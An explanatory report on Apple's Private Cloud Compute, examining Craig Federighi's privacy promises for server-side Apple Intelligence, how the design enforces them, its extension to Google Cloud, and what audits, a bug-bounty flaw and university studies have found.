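# Craig Federighi on Private Cloud Compute and verifiable privacy for server-side AI

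## What Federighi promised in 2024 and the problem it answered

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system Apple built for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that rewrite and summarise text, make images, and let the assistant Siri draw on a person's messages, mail and calendar. Craig Federighi presented both when Apple announced them at its annual developer conference on 10 June 2024. He is Apple's senior vice president of software engineering and has also run its AI work since late 2025, as Rechsteiner reported in *Bericht* (2026).

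Federighi told the audience that PCC would use a person's data only to answer the request, that it would keep nothing, and that Apple itself could not see the data. He added that outside experts could verify these promises. Technology companies often make promises like the first three, but offering a way to check them is unusual. Apple's offer responded to a problem specific to AI on servers.

### Why the server has to read the request

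Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, such as a summary of an email. With on-device processing, the phone or computer runs the model on its own chip, so the email never leaves the device. Apple does as much as it can this way. But in the keynote, officially transcribed in Apple's *Keynote (ASL)*, Federighi conceded that some requests need models "larger than what fits in your pocket today".

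Such requests can involve intimate information. Federighi's example of a useful question was whether he would miss his daughter's play because a meeting had been moved to late afternoon. To answer, the software has to work out who his daughter is, find the details of the play she sent days before, and look up the meeting's time and place and the traffic between there and the play. He did not say where that request would run. If it ran on a server, a fair amount of information about his family would be sent there too.

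Messaging services handle this sort of worry well with end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company's servers deliver the text without being able to read it. But a language model computes its answer from the words of the request, so the machine that runs the model needs those words in readable form. Federighi told WIRED in September 2024, in an interview quoted in MacStories' *Craig Federighi on Apple's Private Cloud Compute Architecture*, that "the data had to at some level be readable by the server" and that end-to-end encryption in which the server learns nothing "wasn't possible here".

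Confusingly, Apple's own documents do use the phrase "end-to-end encryption" for PCC. As MacStories notes, they mean that a request stays encrypted from the user's device to a PCC node, the server that decrypts and answers it. The receiving end is therefore a computer in a data centre rather than a friend's phone, as it would be with a message, and the encryption gives no protection once the node has decrypted the request.

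At that point the worry is privileged access, the administrator powers that could let staff see or copy data on a running server. Operators ordinarily want these powers so they can diagnose failures, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password gets them too.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's top software engineer on AI*, Federighi could not rule out that faster devices would one day make PCC unnecessary. Even then, he thought, a phone would need outside sources for some facts, such as a restaurant's new opening times.

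### A policy and a technical limit

At a press briefing after the keynote, Federighi said that a conventional cloud service could take a request and "go right into the log file, save it to a database", and perhaps add it to a profile of the user. He said people who use such a service are "putting a lot of faith" in the company behind it. BusinessGhana's *When it comes to using generative AI, can you trust Apple?* reprints CNET's account of his remarks.

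In the keynote he was more specific about the problem with relying on faith. Because only a server's owner can access its software, customers cannot verify a company's claim that it does not misuse their data, and they cannot tell if the practice later changes.

A privacy policy describes how a company intends to behave, but the company can break it or rewrite it. An engineer can also breach it accidentally by leaving a debugging log on. A technical limit restricts what the company can do. If a server has no disk, for example, nobody can save a request to disk on that server, whatever the policy permits.

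But people outside Apple have to take the company's word for a technical limit that it designs and installs itself. Apple could later add a disk, or load new software that copies requests to another machine. The limit is worth much more if outsiders can check that it is in place and stays there.

Federighi's model for this was the iPhone. Independent experts can obtain its software image, the complete compiled software it runs, and keep examining it from version to version. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because a researcher studying an iPhone has the phone in hand but will probably never enter the data centre that houses a PCC node. A downloaded copy of the code proves nothing about a particular node unless something links the two. Federighi's answer, on which much of the promise depends, was that Apple's devices will not connect to any machine whose software Apple has not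 "publicly logged for inspection".

### What he said in June 2024

Federighi made the promise several times on the day of the announcement, and the wording shifted in ways that matter.

In the keynote he said that a device first works out whether it can handle a request itself. If it cannot, it sends PCC only the data relevant to the task. "Your data is never stored or made accessible to Apple", he said. He added that PCC uses the data only to fulfil the request, and that independent experts can inspect the code on the servers to verify this.

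In a written statement the same day, published in a press release from Apple (2024), Federighi made the broader claim that the data is "never accessible to anyone, including Apple", which covers hackers and governments as well as the company's staff. He said that PCC never stores the data, "making sure" that nobody can reach it. But not storing the data doesn't ensure this, because the data is still in the server's memory while the model works, and someone with privileged access could copy it then. He was a little more careful about verification than in the keynote, saying that Apple has designed the system so that experts can verify the protections.

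A few hours later, Federighi extended the promise to data in memory, telling Fast Company that no one, "not even Apple, would have any visibility onto that information", even while Apple's data centre was processing the request. This is the strongest form of the claim and the hardest to meet, because it denies access to Apple's own administrators at the one moment when the text is readable. He contrasted this with rival services, which he did not name, and called their guarantees limited, "if you can call them that".

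Some of the strongest claims in the Fast Company article come from its reporter, Michael Grothaus, rather than from Federighi. Grothaus writes that PCC servers cannot possibly store requests, that the system cryptographically destroys the information after replying, and that readers need not take Apple's word for any of it. He was summarizing a system that Apple had announced hours before, and his summary is not evidence that it works.

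Apple's engineers set a stiffer test than Federighi did. Their technical post of the same day, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, requires that researchers be able to verify the guarantees. In a passage that BusinessGhana quotes, it also requires that they be able to confirm that the software in live use is the same software they inspected. Apple still works to five requirements, which a follow-up from June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, lists:

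- stateless computation, which means using data only to answer the request and keeping none of it afterwards
- enforceable guarantees
- no privileged access to running servers
- non-targetability, which means that an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system
- verifiable transparency

Non-targetability belongs with Federighi's promise, although neither the keynote nor his written statement mentions it. A system could protect almost everybody and still let someone direct one journalist's requests to a compromised server, which would make "never accessible to anyone" false for that journalist.

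### The September interview

Federighi gave his fullest account to WIRED, around the launch of the iPhone 16. AppleInsider's *Craig Federighi talks about the challenges behind keeping Apple Intelligence private* quotes him as saying that the goal from the start was to extend to the cloud the kind of privacy guarantee that Apple had established for processing on the iPhone. He called this "the mission statement". Because the server had to read the data, Apple needed to keep the processing "hermetically sealed inside of a privacy bubble with your phone".

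The interview adds some detail to the bubble metaphor. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence servers are really basic, says Craig Federighi*, the servers are deliberately plain. They have no hard drive or other storage that keeps data after a restart, and they generate a new random encryption key for their file system each time they start up, so a rebooted server can't recover anything from before. The usual data-centre tools that could expose a request, such as loggers and the load balancers that spread traffic across machines, sit outside the trust boundary, the line around the components that may handle readable user data. These details are in WIRED's prose and 9to5Mac's summary of it, and neither quotes Federighi for them.

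Apple publishes a record of its server software in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but not secretly edit. A user's device will not send a request to a server whose software is missing from that list. Federighi himself called this refusal to connect one of the most unique elements of the design and "totally critical to the trust model". He was right, because without it the experts could study one program while the servers ran another.

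9to5Mac was premature in telling readers that absolutely anyone could check that the system works as Apple says. When Federighi called the rollout "delightfully uneventful", Apple's position was that nobody had found a flaw, but only researchers Apple had selected had the tools to look for one. The security and cryptography specialists WIRED consulted thought PCC promising but, as MacStories reports, had not yet spent significant time studying it. The quiet launch is therefore weak evidence that the design is sound, because it would have looked much the same if there were a flaw that few people were in a position to find.

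### What the promise left out

Private Cloud Compute's protections never covered requests sent to ChatGPT. In the same keynote, Federighi announced that Siri and Apple's writing tools could pass questions, photos and documents to OpenAI's chatbot, which he presented as an external model. As a safeguard, the device asks for the user's consent before sharing anything. Federighi also said that requests from people using ChatGPT without an account "will not be logged", but he described no way for outsiders to confirm this by inspecting OpenAI's servers. Earlier in the presentation, he had treated this kind of promise as inadequate.

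The promise of "never accessible to anyone" also covers only what people write and receive, not every fact about a request. According to Apple's privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, the company collects the approximate size of each PCC request and response, which features the request used, and how long it took. Apple says that this information includes none of the content and that it does not link the information to the user's account.

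### The same promise on Google's servers

Two years later, Federighi repeated the claim about a system that had changed a good deal. At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple introduced a rebuilt Siri that used models developed with help from Google. Federighi said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone", as Welch reported in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) reports that he also called privacy "non-negotiable" that month.

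In 2024 Federighi was talking about Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Ars Technica's *Apple says its AI is still private* reports that by 2026 the most capable of the new models, AFM Cloud Pro, ran on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, while the other server models stayed on Apple's hardware. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Federighi says that Apple runs none of the models Google deploys to its customers and does not use Google's infrastructure for deploying them. Apple's software therefore handles the request, but the building and the machines are still Google's, so Apple's promise to keep data from "anyone" now also has to cover Google, which has staff on the premises.

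Apple says that PCC's requirements are the same on Google's servers as on its own, and that outside researchers can verify both. But its announcement said that the Google-hosted servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Federighi said "never" in the present tense, when some of the protections meant to make that true on Google's servers were not yet in place. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, written before the public release, noted that no independent researchers had yet tested the new Siri in real-world use.

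Stripped of the superlatives, Federighi's statements and the requirements that Apple published alongside them come to four claims:

1. PCC uses the data in a request only to answer it, and keeps none of it afterwards.
2. Nobody at Apple can read a request, even while a node is processing it.
3. An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system.
4. Independent experts can verify these protections, and can confirm that the live servers run the software they examined.

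## How the design is meant to enforce the promise

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of PCC comes from Apple's own documents, which are good evidence of what its engineers set out to build but weaker evidence of how the servers behave in use. Apple has paid $150,000 for one security flaw in the system, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Federighi's claims depend on different parts of the design, and some parts are much stronger than others.

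### What the five requirements rule out

Apple published its five requirements in June 2024 and explained them by describing how ordinary cloud services fail. One requirement, stateless computation, bars Apple from keeping a user's data, even in logs or for debugging, and bars its staff from seeing the data, even during processing.

An enforceable guarantee is a technical limit rather than a policy, and engineers must be able to analyse every component it depends on. Apple's example of a bad dependency is a load balancer that decrypts traffic before passing it on, because someone troubleshooting it could end up logging thousands of requests. PCC's load balancers therefore have no decryption keys.

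The ban on privileged access to running servers applies even in emergencies, when an administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy user data. Staff must also have no way to increase their powers over a running server, such as by loading extra software.

Non-targetability has to hold even against attackers who can tamper with servers before delivery or get into the data centre. Apple concedes that someone with enough skill and physical access might extract data from a node while it is working, so "never accessible to anyone" is not literally true. Non-targetability requires only that reaching a particular person would take an attack so broad that somebody would probably notice.

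The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is what lets researchers check the other four.

### Getting permission without giving a name

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that when a user clicked Summarize on a long email, macOS 15.4 sent the task to PCC, while proofreading, rewriting and Mail's automatic preview summaries ran on the Mac. The software chooses where to run each task without telling the user, and no setting keeps everything on the device. Users can find out afterwards by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report, a log of requests that they can export from the device's privacy settings.

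PCC is expensive to run and free to use, so Apple has to restrict who can use it. The Mac must prove it is allowed to use the service, but an ordinary login would let Apple connect the email to an account. Apple solves this with a blind signature, a way of signing something without seeing it.

In the textbook version, the signer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends the signer m·rᵉ. The signer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m back. The signer saw only m·rᵉ, which could have hidden any token because r was random. When the signed token is used later, the signer can verify it but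 can't tell which device it came from.

*The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* compares these tokens to arcade coins, because an arcade machine accepts a valid coin without identifying who bought it. The guide is AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service.

PCC uses blind signatures twice, as Dittmar and colleagues explain:

1. The Mac identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service. If the user and device are eligible, the service issues a Token Granting Token (TGT), the long-lived credential that shows a device may use PCC.
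2. The Mac presents the TGT to a separate Token Granting Service, which returns a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs), each intended for a single request.

The Identity Service identifies the user but takes no part in handling requests. The Token Granting Service can limit how many one-time tokens (OTTs) it issues, or block an abused token granting token (TGT), without identifying the user. Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's servers skipped some of the token checks described in the company's documentation.

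### Choosing which servers can read the email

Before sending the email, the Mac has to establish which servers it can trust. It contacts PCC's load balancer, which returns a list of nodes that are likely to be free.

Each node provides an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. The statement contains cryptographic fingerprints of the code, called measurements, which change if the code does. The Mac compares the measurements with the releases in Apple's transparency log and won't send anything to a node that doesn't match. It also checks a certificate that Apple issues for each node's hardware.

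An attestation would be useless if a dishonest server could show a valid one and then supply another machine's encryption key. As AI Engineer explains, the key therefore has to belong to the same environment that the attestation describes. On a PCC node, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor built into Apple's chips, controls the decryption keys and prevents anyone from copying or extracting them.

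The Mac encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each node on the list. PCC nodes that are not on the list cannot read the email.

The list limits how many requests an attacker can read by taking over one node. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PCC has 10,000 nodes and that 40 of them, chosen at random, can read each request. An attacker who takes over one node can then read at most 40/10,000, or 0.4%, of requests, and cannot choose whose. The figure could be lower in practice, because only one of the 40 needs to receive the request. If that node is also chosen at random, the compromised node receives one request in 10,000, and the attacker would have to intercept the rest of the 0.4% elsewhere.

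The protection weakens fairly quickly as the attacker takes over more nodes. If 100 nodes are compromised, 1% of the total, a given list has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of including at least one of them. That would be a serious breach, but the attacker still couldn't use it to target one particular journalist.

Apple's load balancer picks nodes that are likely to be ready, so the choice is not purely random. Non-targetability depends on the load balancer having no information about who sent the request. An attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a node could still put that node on everyone's list. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically, which should expose a node that appears far too often.

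### Sending it and getting an answer

Even an encrypted request normally reveals the sender's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. PCC requests therefore go through a relay run by another company, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare. The relay receives the address but cannot read the request, while Apple's servers receive the request without the address. This works only as long as Apple and the relay company don't share what they know.

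The Mac attaches an OTT to the outside of the request, where Apple's gateway can check it. The load balancer can also see a little routing information, such as which model the request is for. The TGT travels inside the encrypted part. The node decrypts the request, checks the TGT, runs the model and sends back an encrypted summary. It then deletes the email and the summary.

The relay and the tokens hide who sent the request, but not its contents. If the request includes an email with the user's name and home address, both are still readable once the node decrypts it. The user therefore depends on the node to keep that data private while it is decrypted and to delete it afterwards.

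### What holds the node to its instructions

Cryptography can keep machines without the key from reading an email, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that it cannot force a machine to delete an email it has already read. Deletion depends on the software, so most of Apple's engineering on the node is meant to ensure that the right software is running and that nobody can change it.

The servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Secure Boot checks each piece of software as the machine starts, and the Secure Enclave loads a list of the programs Apple has approved for that node. The code that will handle the email is fixed before the email arrives, because nobody can add to the list while the node is running and the system blocks programs from generating new code as they run. Generating new code is a common way for attackers to get their own instructions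 onto a machine.

Apple left out the remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a distant server and type commands, along with debugging tools and general-purpose logging. A node can send out only the logs and measurements that engineers specified in advance, and Apple says several independent layers of review check that these contain no user data. Administrators therefore have no tool for looking at a request, but the design still depends on Apple's reviewers to spot a log entry that reveals too much.

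Apple also planned for mistakes in its own code. The program that runs the model deletes the user's data when each request ends, and the node periodically clears and replaces the memory areas that handle this data, in case any remains.

Storage has a similar backstop, which explains the press reports that PCC servers have no persistent storage. Apple describes a data volume that a node can write to while running. The volume's encryption key changes at every restart, and the Secure Enclave never saves the old key. So the servers have storage, but user data on it can't be read after a restart. Mortensen also talks about removing the disk, but only to illustrate the principle.

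A node discards the data volume's key only when it reboots, which may be long after a request ends. If a bug wrote part of an email to the volume and the node then ran for a month, the text could stay there the whole time. Apple's promise to delete data after each response depends on the software working properly, and discarding the key only limits how long a failure can last.

These protections do little if someone has altered the hardware. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams inspect it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. This inspection must be complete before the server gets the certificate that users' devices require.

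### When outsiders get to see the software

The transparency log holds only fingerprints of the software, but researchers need the software itself. Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of its inclusion in the log, or after relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner.

A release that Apple logs on 1 March could be handling people's email that day, while researchers might have to wait until 30 May to examine it. Federighi's statement that devices connect only to software that Apple has "publicly logged for inspection" is accurate, but the inspection can come well after the logging. Apple cannot use the delay to substitute a cleaner version, because the substitute's fingerprint would not match the logged one, so the rule makes misconduct risky for Apple even though it does not prevent it in advance.

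The images contain compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Apple has released source code for only some components. According to SecurityWeek, those published in October 2024 include the code that validates attestations, the code that enforces the transparency rules on users' devices, and a filter that keeps user data out of logs. Dittmar and colleagues note that even for these components, researchers cannot compile the source and confirm that they get the same program Apple runs.

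In the images, Apple left the software that starts the machine and the Secure Enclave's operating system unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier platform. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of a detailed security guide and of tools for studying the software, including the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

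### From single requests to conversations

PCC has since taken on harder work than summarising an email. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, records a large expansion of the guide's contents page on 7 July 2026 in *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* (2026). The new topics include speech, video analysis for home security cameras, and agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

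Two entries complicate the account above. One describes an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state", as ConductAtlas shows. Some information must therefore carry over from one request to the next. Siri would find it hard to understand a follow-up question otherwise, but this fits poorly with Apple's 2024 statement that PCC keeps nothing in any form after returning a response. A limit on what carries over could make this harmless, but the contents page doesn't specify it.

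The other entry, on "transitive trust", explains that nodes can check other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device. When a job passes between machines, the device no longer has to check each one itself. It relies on the nodes it did check to apply equally strict checks to the others.

Outside developers can now use PCC in their own apps, according to Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). PCC's protections do not cover other companies' models that an app reaches through the same programming framework.

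### Different hardware on Google Cloud

Apple designs the chip, writes the operating system and runs the data centre for its own servers. The AFM Cloud Pro model runs in Google's data centres, where Apple has to rely on other companies' hardware for equivalent protection.

The design starts with confidential computing, processor features that shield a running program's data from the operator of the machine. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, describes the parts. Intel's processors isolate a virtual machine, a computer that exists in software, from everything else on the server. Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for large AI models, extend this protection to the AI calculations. Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server starts with software that hasn't been tampered with.

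Apple is rightly more cautious than Nvidia, which tells users that with its technology no one, "not even the system's builders, can look at their data". Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, because someone with privileged access to the rest of the server might still learn things through side channels, indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Apple therefore applies its transparency and access rules to all the software on the machine, including the host software that manages the virtual machines. Apple and Google built an open-source version of that host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

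Three further measures deal with the fact that Apple doesn't own the machines:

- Attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised starts from at least two roots of trust, the pieces of hardware that vouch for everything above them. These come from independent vendors, so forging one company's signature should not be enough.
- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored server.
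- Apple alone approves the software. Its devices will not trust a PCC release from Google, even on Google's own machines.

The node also keeps its keys in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input, so a bug in the code that reads incoming requests should not directly expose the keys.

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented this design at an industry conference in June 2026. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he described a scale of cloud AI security from Level 0, where users rely mostly on a company's policies, to Level 3, which adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple wrote it, and its top level closely resembles Apple's own design.

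In theory, the Google version is better than the original in one respect, because no single manufacturer can vouch for the most sensitive components on its own. But it also involves more companies and more complicated software, so there are more places where someone could make a mistake.

### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

In June, Apple promised to phase in the remaining protections, publish all the software images, provide research tools, give researchers access to live nodes through its bug bounty programme, and update the security guide later in the year.

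Krstić's talk fulfilled Apple's promise to share more technical detail that month, but it is unclear how many of its other promises Apple had kept by early December. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as still ramping up, with the new guide and research documents planned for later in 2026. The guide's expanded contents page that month had no entry for Google Cloud. ConductAtlas captured a newer version of the page on 14 August, after what it classed as a minor change. It last checked the page successfully on 21 October, but it tracks only the contents page, so it could have missed additions inside the chapters. Apple's privacy notice of 14 September describes PCC without mentioning Google.

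Some user data was reaching Google Cloud well before then. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported in July that Apple had begun asking users for permission to send data there, including for a feature that generates shapes in Apple's office apps. It is unclear from the prompt whether those requests run inside PCC.

Researchers have had images and tools to work with for PCC on Apple's own chips since 2024. The public evidence that they can do the same for the Google servers is still mostly Apple's statement that they will be able to.

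## What audits, bug reports and experiments have found

Apple opened PCC's server software to all researchers a month after Federighi's September 2024 interview. The Stack's *Apple opens up new AI private cloud for security researchers* dates the change to 24 October, when Apple published the security guide, the VRE and some of PCC's source code, and offered to pay outsiders who found flaws.

Since then, an accounting firm has audited how Apple sets up the servers, a security researcher has found a significant flaw in the servers' start-up software, and two university teams have probed the service from Macs. None has published results from inside a server that was handling users' requests.

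### The tools and the rewards

The VRE runs on any Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. A researcher can use it to list PCC's software releases, check that the transparency log is consistent, and download and start a release. They can then send it requests and change or debug the code as it runs. Apple included a virtual version of the Secure Enclave, which outsiders had not been able to study this way before.

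Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE) is a close but not exact copy of a Private Cloud Compute node. Ordinary programs run in it as they do on a node, but Apple had to adapt the boot process and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to work in a virtual machine. The VRE answers requests with demonstration models. Because it runs on a researcher's own computer, it also leaves out the data centre, including the people who work there.

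Apple's rewards depend on what an attacker could reach and from where:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A remote attacker can run any code, with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attacker can get a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| An attacker in a privileged network position can get such data outside the trust boundary | $150,000 |
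| Someone can run code that attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| A deployment or configuration mistake discloses data | $50,000 |

An attacker in a privileged network position controls part of the network around the target, as a rogue data-centre employee might. Apple also said it would consider rewards for serious problems outside these categories. The table covers sensitive information about a request as well as its text, which is relevant to the best-documented flaw so far.

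### The audits

Apple commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine part of PCC and publishes the results as SOC 3 reports. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of examinations created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a SOC 3 report, a company's managers state in writing that specific safeguards worked over a set period, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether they did. The published reports include that opinion and Apple's description of the system, but don't list the auditor's individual tests.

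Apple issues a report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The earliest, Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025), covers 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025. The firm signed it on 4 February 2026, almost 20 months after Federighi's keynote. A later report covers May 2025 to April 2026. In both, Ernst & Young gave "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, that Apple's controls "were effective throughout the period".

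The opinion covers Apple's PCC Provisioning System, which turns newly built machines into nodes that users' devices will trust. Provisioning ends with a ceremony at which Apple issues the machine's certificate, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part. A software toolkit runs five checks on each machine, and a machine that fails any of them gets no certificate. The toolkit also compares the software on each node with the transparency log. Another control confirms that the offline signing equipment has issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

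Ernst & Young examined the controls that are supposed to stop Apple, or a group of its employees, from secretly certifying a doctored server. This examination provides useful evidence that the VRE cannot, because a researcher studying the published software would have no way to notice such a server.

But the audit firm gives no opinion on the "performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risk. It also did not check physical security at sites that Apple doesn't run. Since well before Google became involved, PCC has used some co-location facilities, which are data centres that rent space to many companies. Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC to guard them, and reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year.

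The audit is decent evidence that Apple certified only approved machines, but much weaker evidence about what those machines did with requests afterwards. Apple states that the report's main purpose is to describe the controls on the hardware, operating system and firmware of the machines it provisions. Apple's commitments in the report also include keeping decrypted data only for as long as a request takes, and blocking administrators' commands on running nodes, but an opinion that Apple met its commitments does not confirm that nodes delete users' emails.

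The report is also intended only for Apple, members of its programme for security researchers and its enterprise customers. Under a notice at the front, everyone else "may not rely on the Report". Auditors use such wording to limit their legal liability, but it fits awkwardly with a promise that the public need not take Apple's word.

### A flaw in the start-up software

Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, found the flaw that earned the $150,000 reward, as Amir reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). He used the VRE to find the flaw, which is publicly listed as CVE-2026-20685.

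When a node starts up, it downloads and unpacks parts of its own software. The program that does this did not properly check where it put the files, so a malicious package could place files elsewhere on the node. Sentry describes how Selmanaj used the flaw to send the node's telemetry, the routine records of its activity, to a server he controlled outside the trust boundary. The source code Apple had published included a function for a check that could have prevented this, but the function was empty.

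The telemetry consisted of metadata about requests. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists the app that made each request, the kind of task, request identifiers, response times and the number of tokens, which are the small units of text a model processes. The number of tokens shows roughly how long a prompt was. The list contains no prompts or answers. Apple says it collects some of this metadata itself, but outsiders are not supposed to have any of it.

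Selmanaj tested the flaw only in the VRE, so he did not show that any real user's information had leaked. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official catalogue entry, Apple says that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might be able to "leak sensitive information". The entry rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, which is medium severity, and recorded no known exploitation when MITRE published it on 18 May 2026. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3.

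The reward suggests that Apple took the flaw more seriously than its "medium" rating implies. In the 2024 reward table, $150,000 is the maximum for getting user data or sensitive information past the trust boundary from a privileged network position.

Selmanaj's finding about attestation is more worrying than the leaked metadata. According to Cyber Security News, attestation confirmed that the node had the approved software installed but did not measure the files on the writable data volume, some of which changed how that software behaved. A user's phone would have accepted the tampered node as clean. Apple describes its fix as better validation of file paths, which blocks this attack. The catalogue entry lists no change to what attestation measures.

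MITRE lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected, so the flaw was probably present during at least part of the year for which Ernst & Young found Apple's controls effective. The two findings are compatible, since the auditors warn that controls can miss weaknesses in the technology's design, but a clean audit does not rule out serious bugs in the software.

An outsider used Apple's public tools to find a real problem, and Apple paid him and fixed it, which is how Federighi said the system would work. But the problem also counts against his promise, because it could let information leave a node that Apple had designed to be sealed.

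### Probing the live service

Dittmar and colleagues sent requests to Apple's live service rather than studying a copy of the server software in the VRE. They reverse-engineered the PCC software on a Mac mini with some protections turned off, and confirmed their findings on an iPhone that Apple supplies for security research. They also wrote a chat program that could send PCC any question, a feature Apple did not offer at the time. According to their conference slides, they made more than 40,000 requests in all.

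Their basic finding favours Apple. The devices really do use the PCC protocol, and the program that sends requests also validates the node's attestation.

The token system was looser than Apple's documentation suggested. The team found three departures from it:

- An OTT, which should work once, worked between two and five times before the service refused it.
- Apple's documentation described a check that each OTT came from the TGT sent with it, but the service accepted pairs from two different Macs.
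- Nodes accepted a TGT without a valid signature, provided that the request also carried a valid OTT.

The published source code does include a signature check for TGTs. A second team, which studied stolen tokens, found a setting in the same code that lets a request through even when the check fails. That setting is the default, which probably explains the result.

None of this lets anyone read somebody else's request. The checks control who can use a free service and how much, so skipping them mostly creates a risk of abuse for Apple. But Dittmar and colleagues found one privacy weakness in the tokens. The device makes each OTT from its TGT and a random value called a salt, and anyone who has all three can work out which requests belong together. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request. The node needs the salt to check that an OTT matches its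 TGT, but the service wasn't enforcing that check, so sending the salt exposed users to a small privacy risk without serving its purpose.

The team reported its findings to Apple before publishing them. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. That decision is defensible for the TGT signature, since Apple had said it might use TGTs against abuse in the future, but harder to defend for the "one-time" token, which works five times.

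### Why independent answers do not prove deletion

Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. Their chat program deliberately left out previous questions and answers, so any sign of them in a reply would have suggested that the node was storing data, but no reply showed any. When they repeated selected requests between December 2025 and early March 2026, they got the same results, which indicates that the model had not changed.

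This rules out retention in which the service stores what a user said and uses it to shape later answers. It can't detect a copy that the service never uses. For example, a node might summarise a letter from someone's doctor and also write the letter to a log. If the same person asks for a summary of a train timetable the next day, the timetable summary will be the same whether or not the log exists.

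Answers that don't depend on earlier requests are only weak evidence in Apple's favour, though dependent answers would have been good evidence against it. The team therefore go too far when they write in their introduction that showing independence from earlier inputs would amount to "proving privacy claims". Similarly, an unchanging model suggests that Apple was not continually training on users' requests, but Apple could have been saving them to train a later model.

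Most of the 40,000 requests were exam-style questions for measuring the model's accuracy, so they add less to the privacy evidence than one might expect from the total. The experiments also ended months before Apple's guide listed agents that carry some information from one request to the next. A test for leftover context would be harder to interpret on those agents because they are meant to retain some information.

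### Stolen tokens

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at Ohio State University showed in *Too Private to Tell* (2026) that PCC's tokens worked on a Mac that Apple had never issued them to. Their attack, Serpent, works because nothing in a token ties it to a particular device, and the service does not ask for proof that the sender is the token's rightful owner.

The attacker must first get malicious software onto the victim's Mac. In the main version of the attack, the victim must also click "Allow" when macOS asks whether the software may read a stored credential. The researchers think many people would, because such prompts are common and hard to understand. That is plausible, but they ran all their experiments on their own machines and did not test it on real users.

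The thief can then use PCC on the victim's allowance. In one experiment, the team used up a Mac's allowance until Apple's service blocked it, then restored its access with tokens from another machine. In a second, they used up the victim's allowance, and the victim's Mac showed only that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. Most people would take that for an outage. Even a victim who recognized the theft could not have cancelled the tokens, and a stolen TGT stayed valid for several days.

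Zhou and colleagues did not show that someone who steals a token could read the victim's requests. A token grants permission to use the service but can't decrypt anything. Serpent is a flaw in Apple's access control, but it isn't evidence against the claim that data is "never accessible to anyone".

PCC's anonymity makes the theft harder to deal with, because the relay hides the thief's internet address and Apple cannot tell the thief's requests from the owner's. Zhou and colleagues want Apple to bind tokens cryptographically to the rightful user's device. Apple would have to do that without giving the device a recognisable identity, or lose the privacy the tokens exist to provide.

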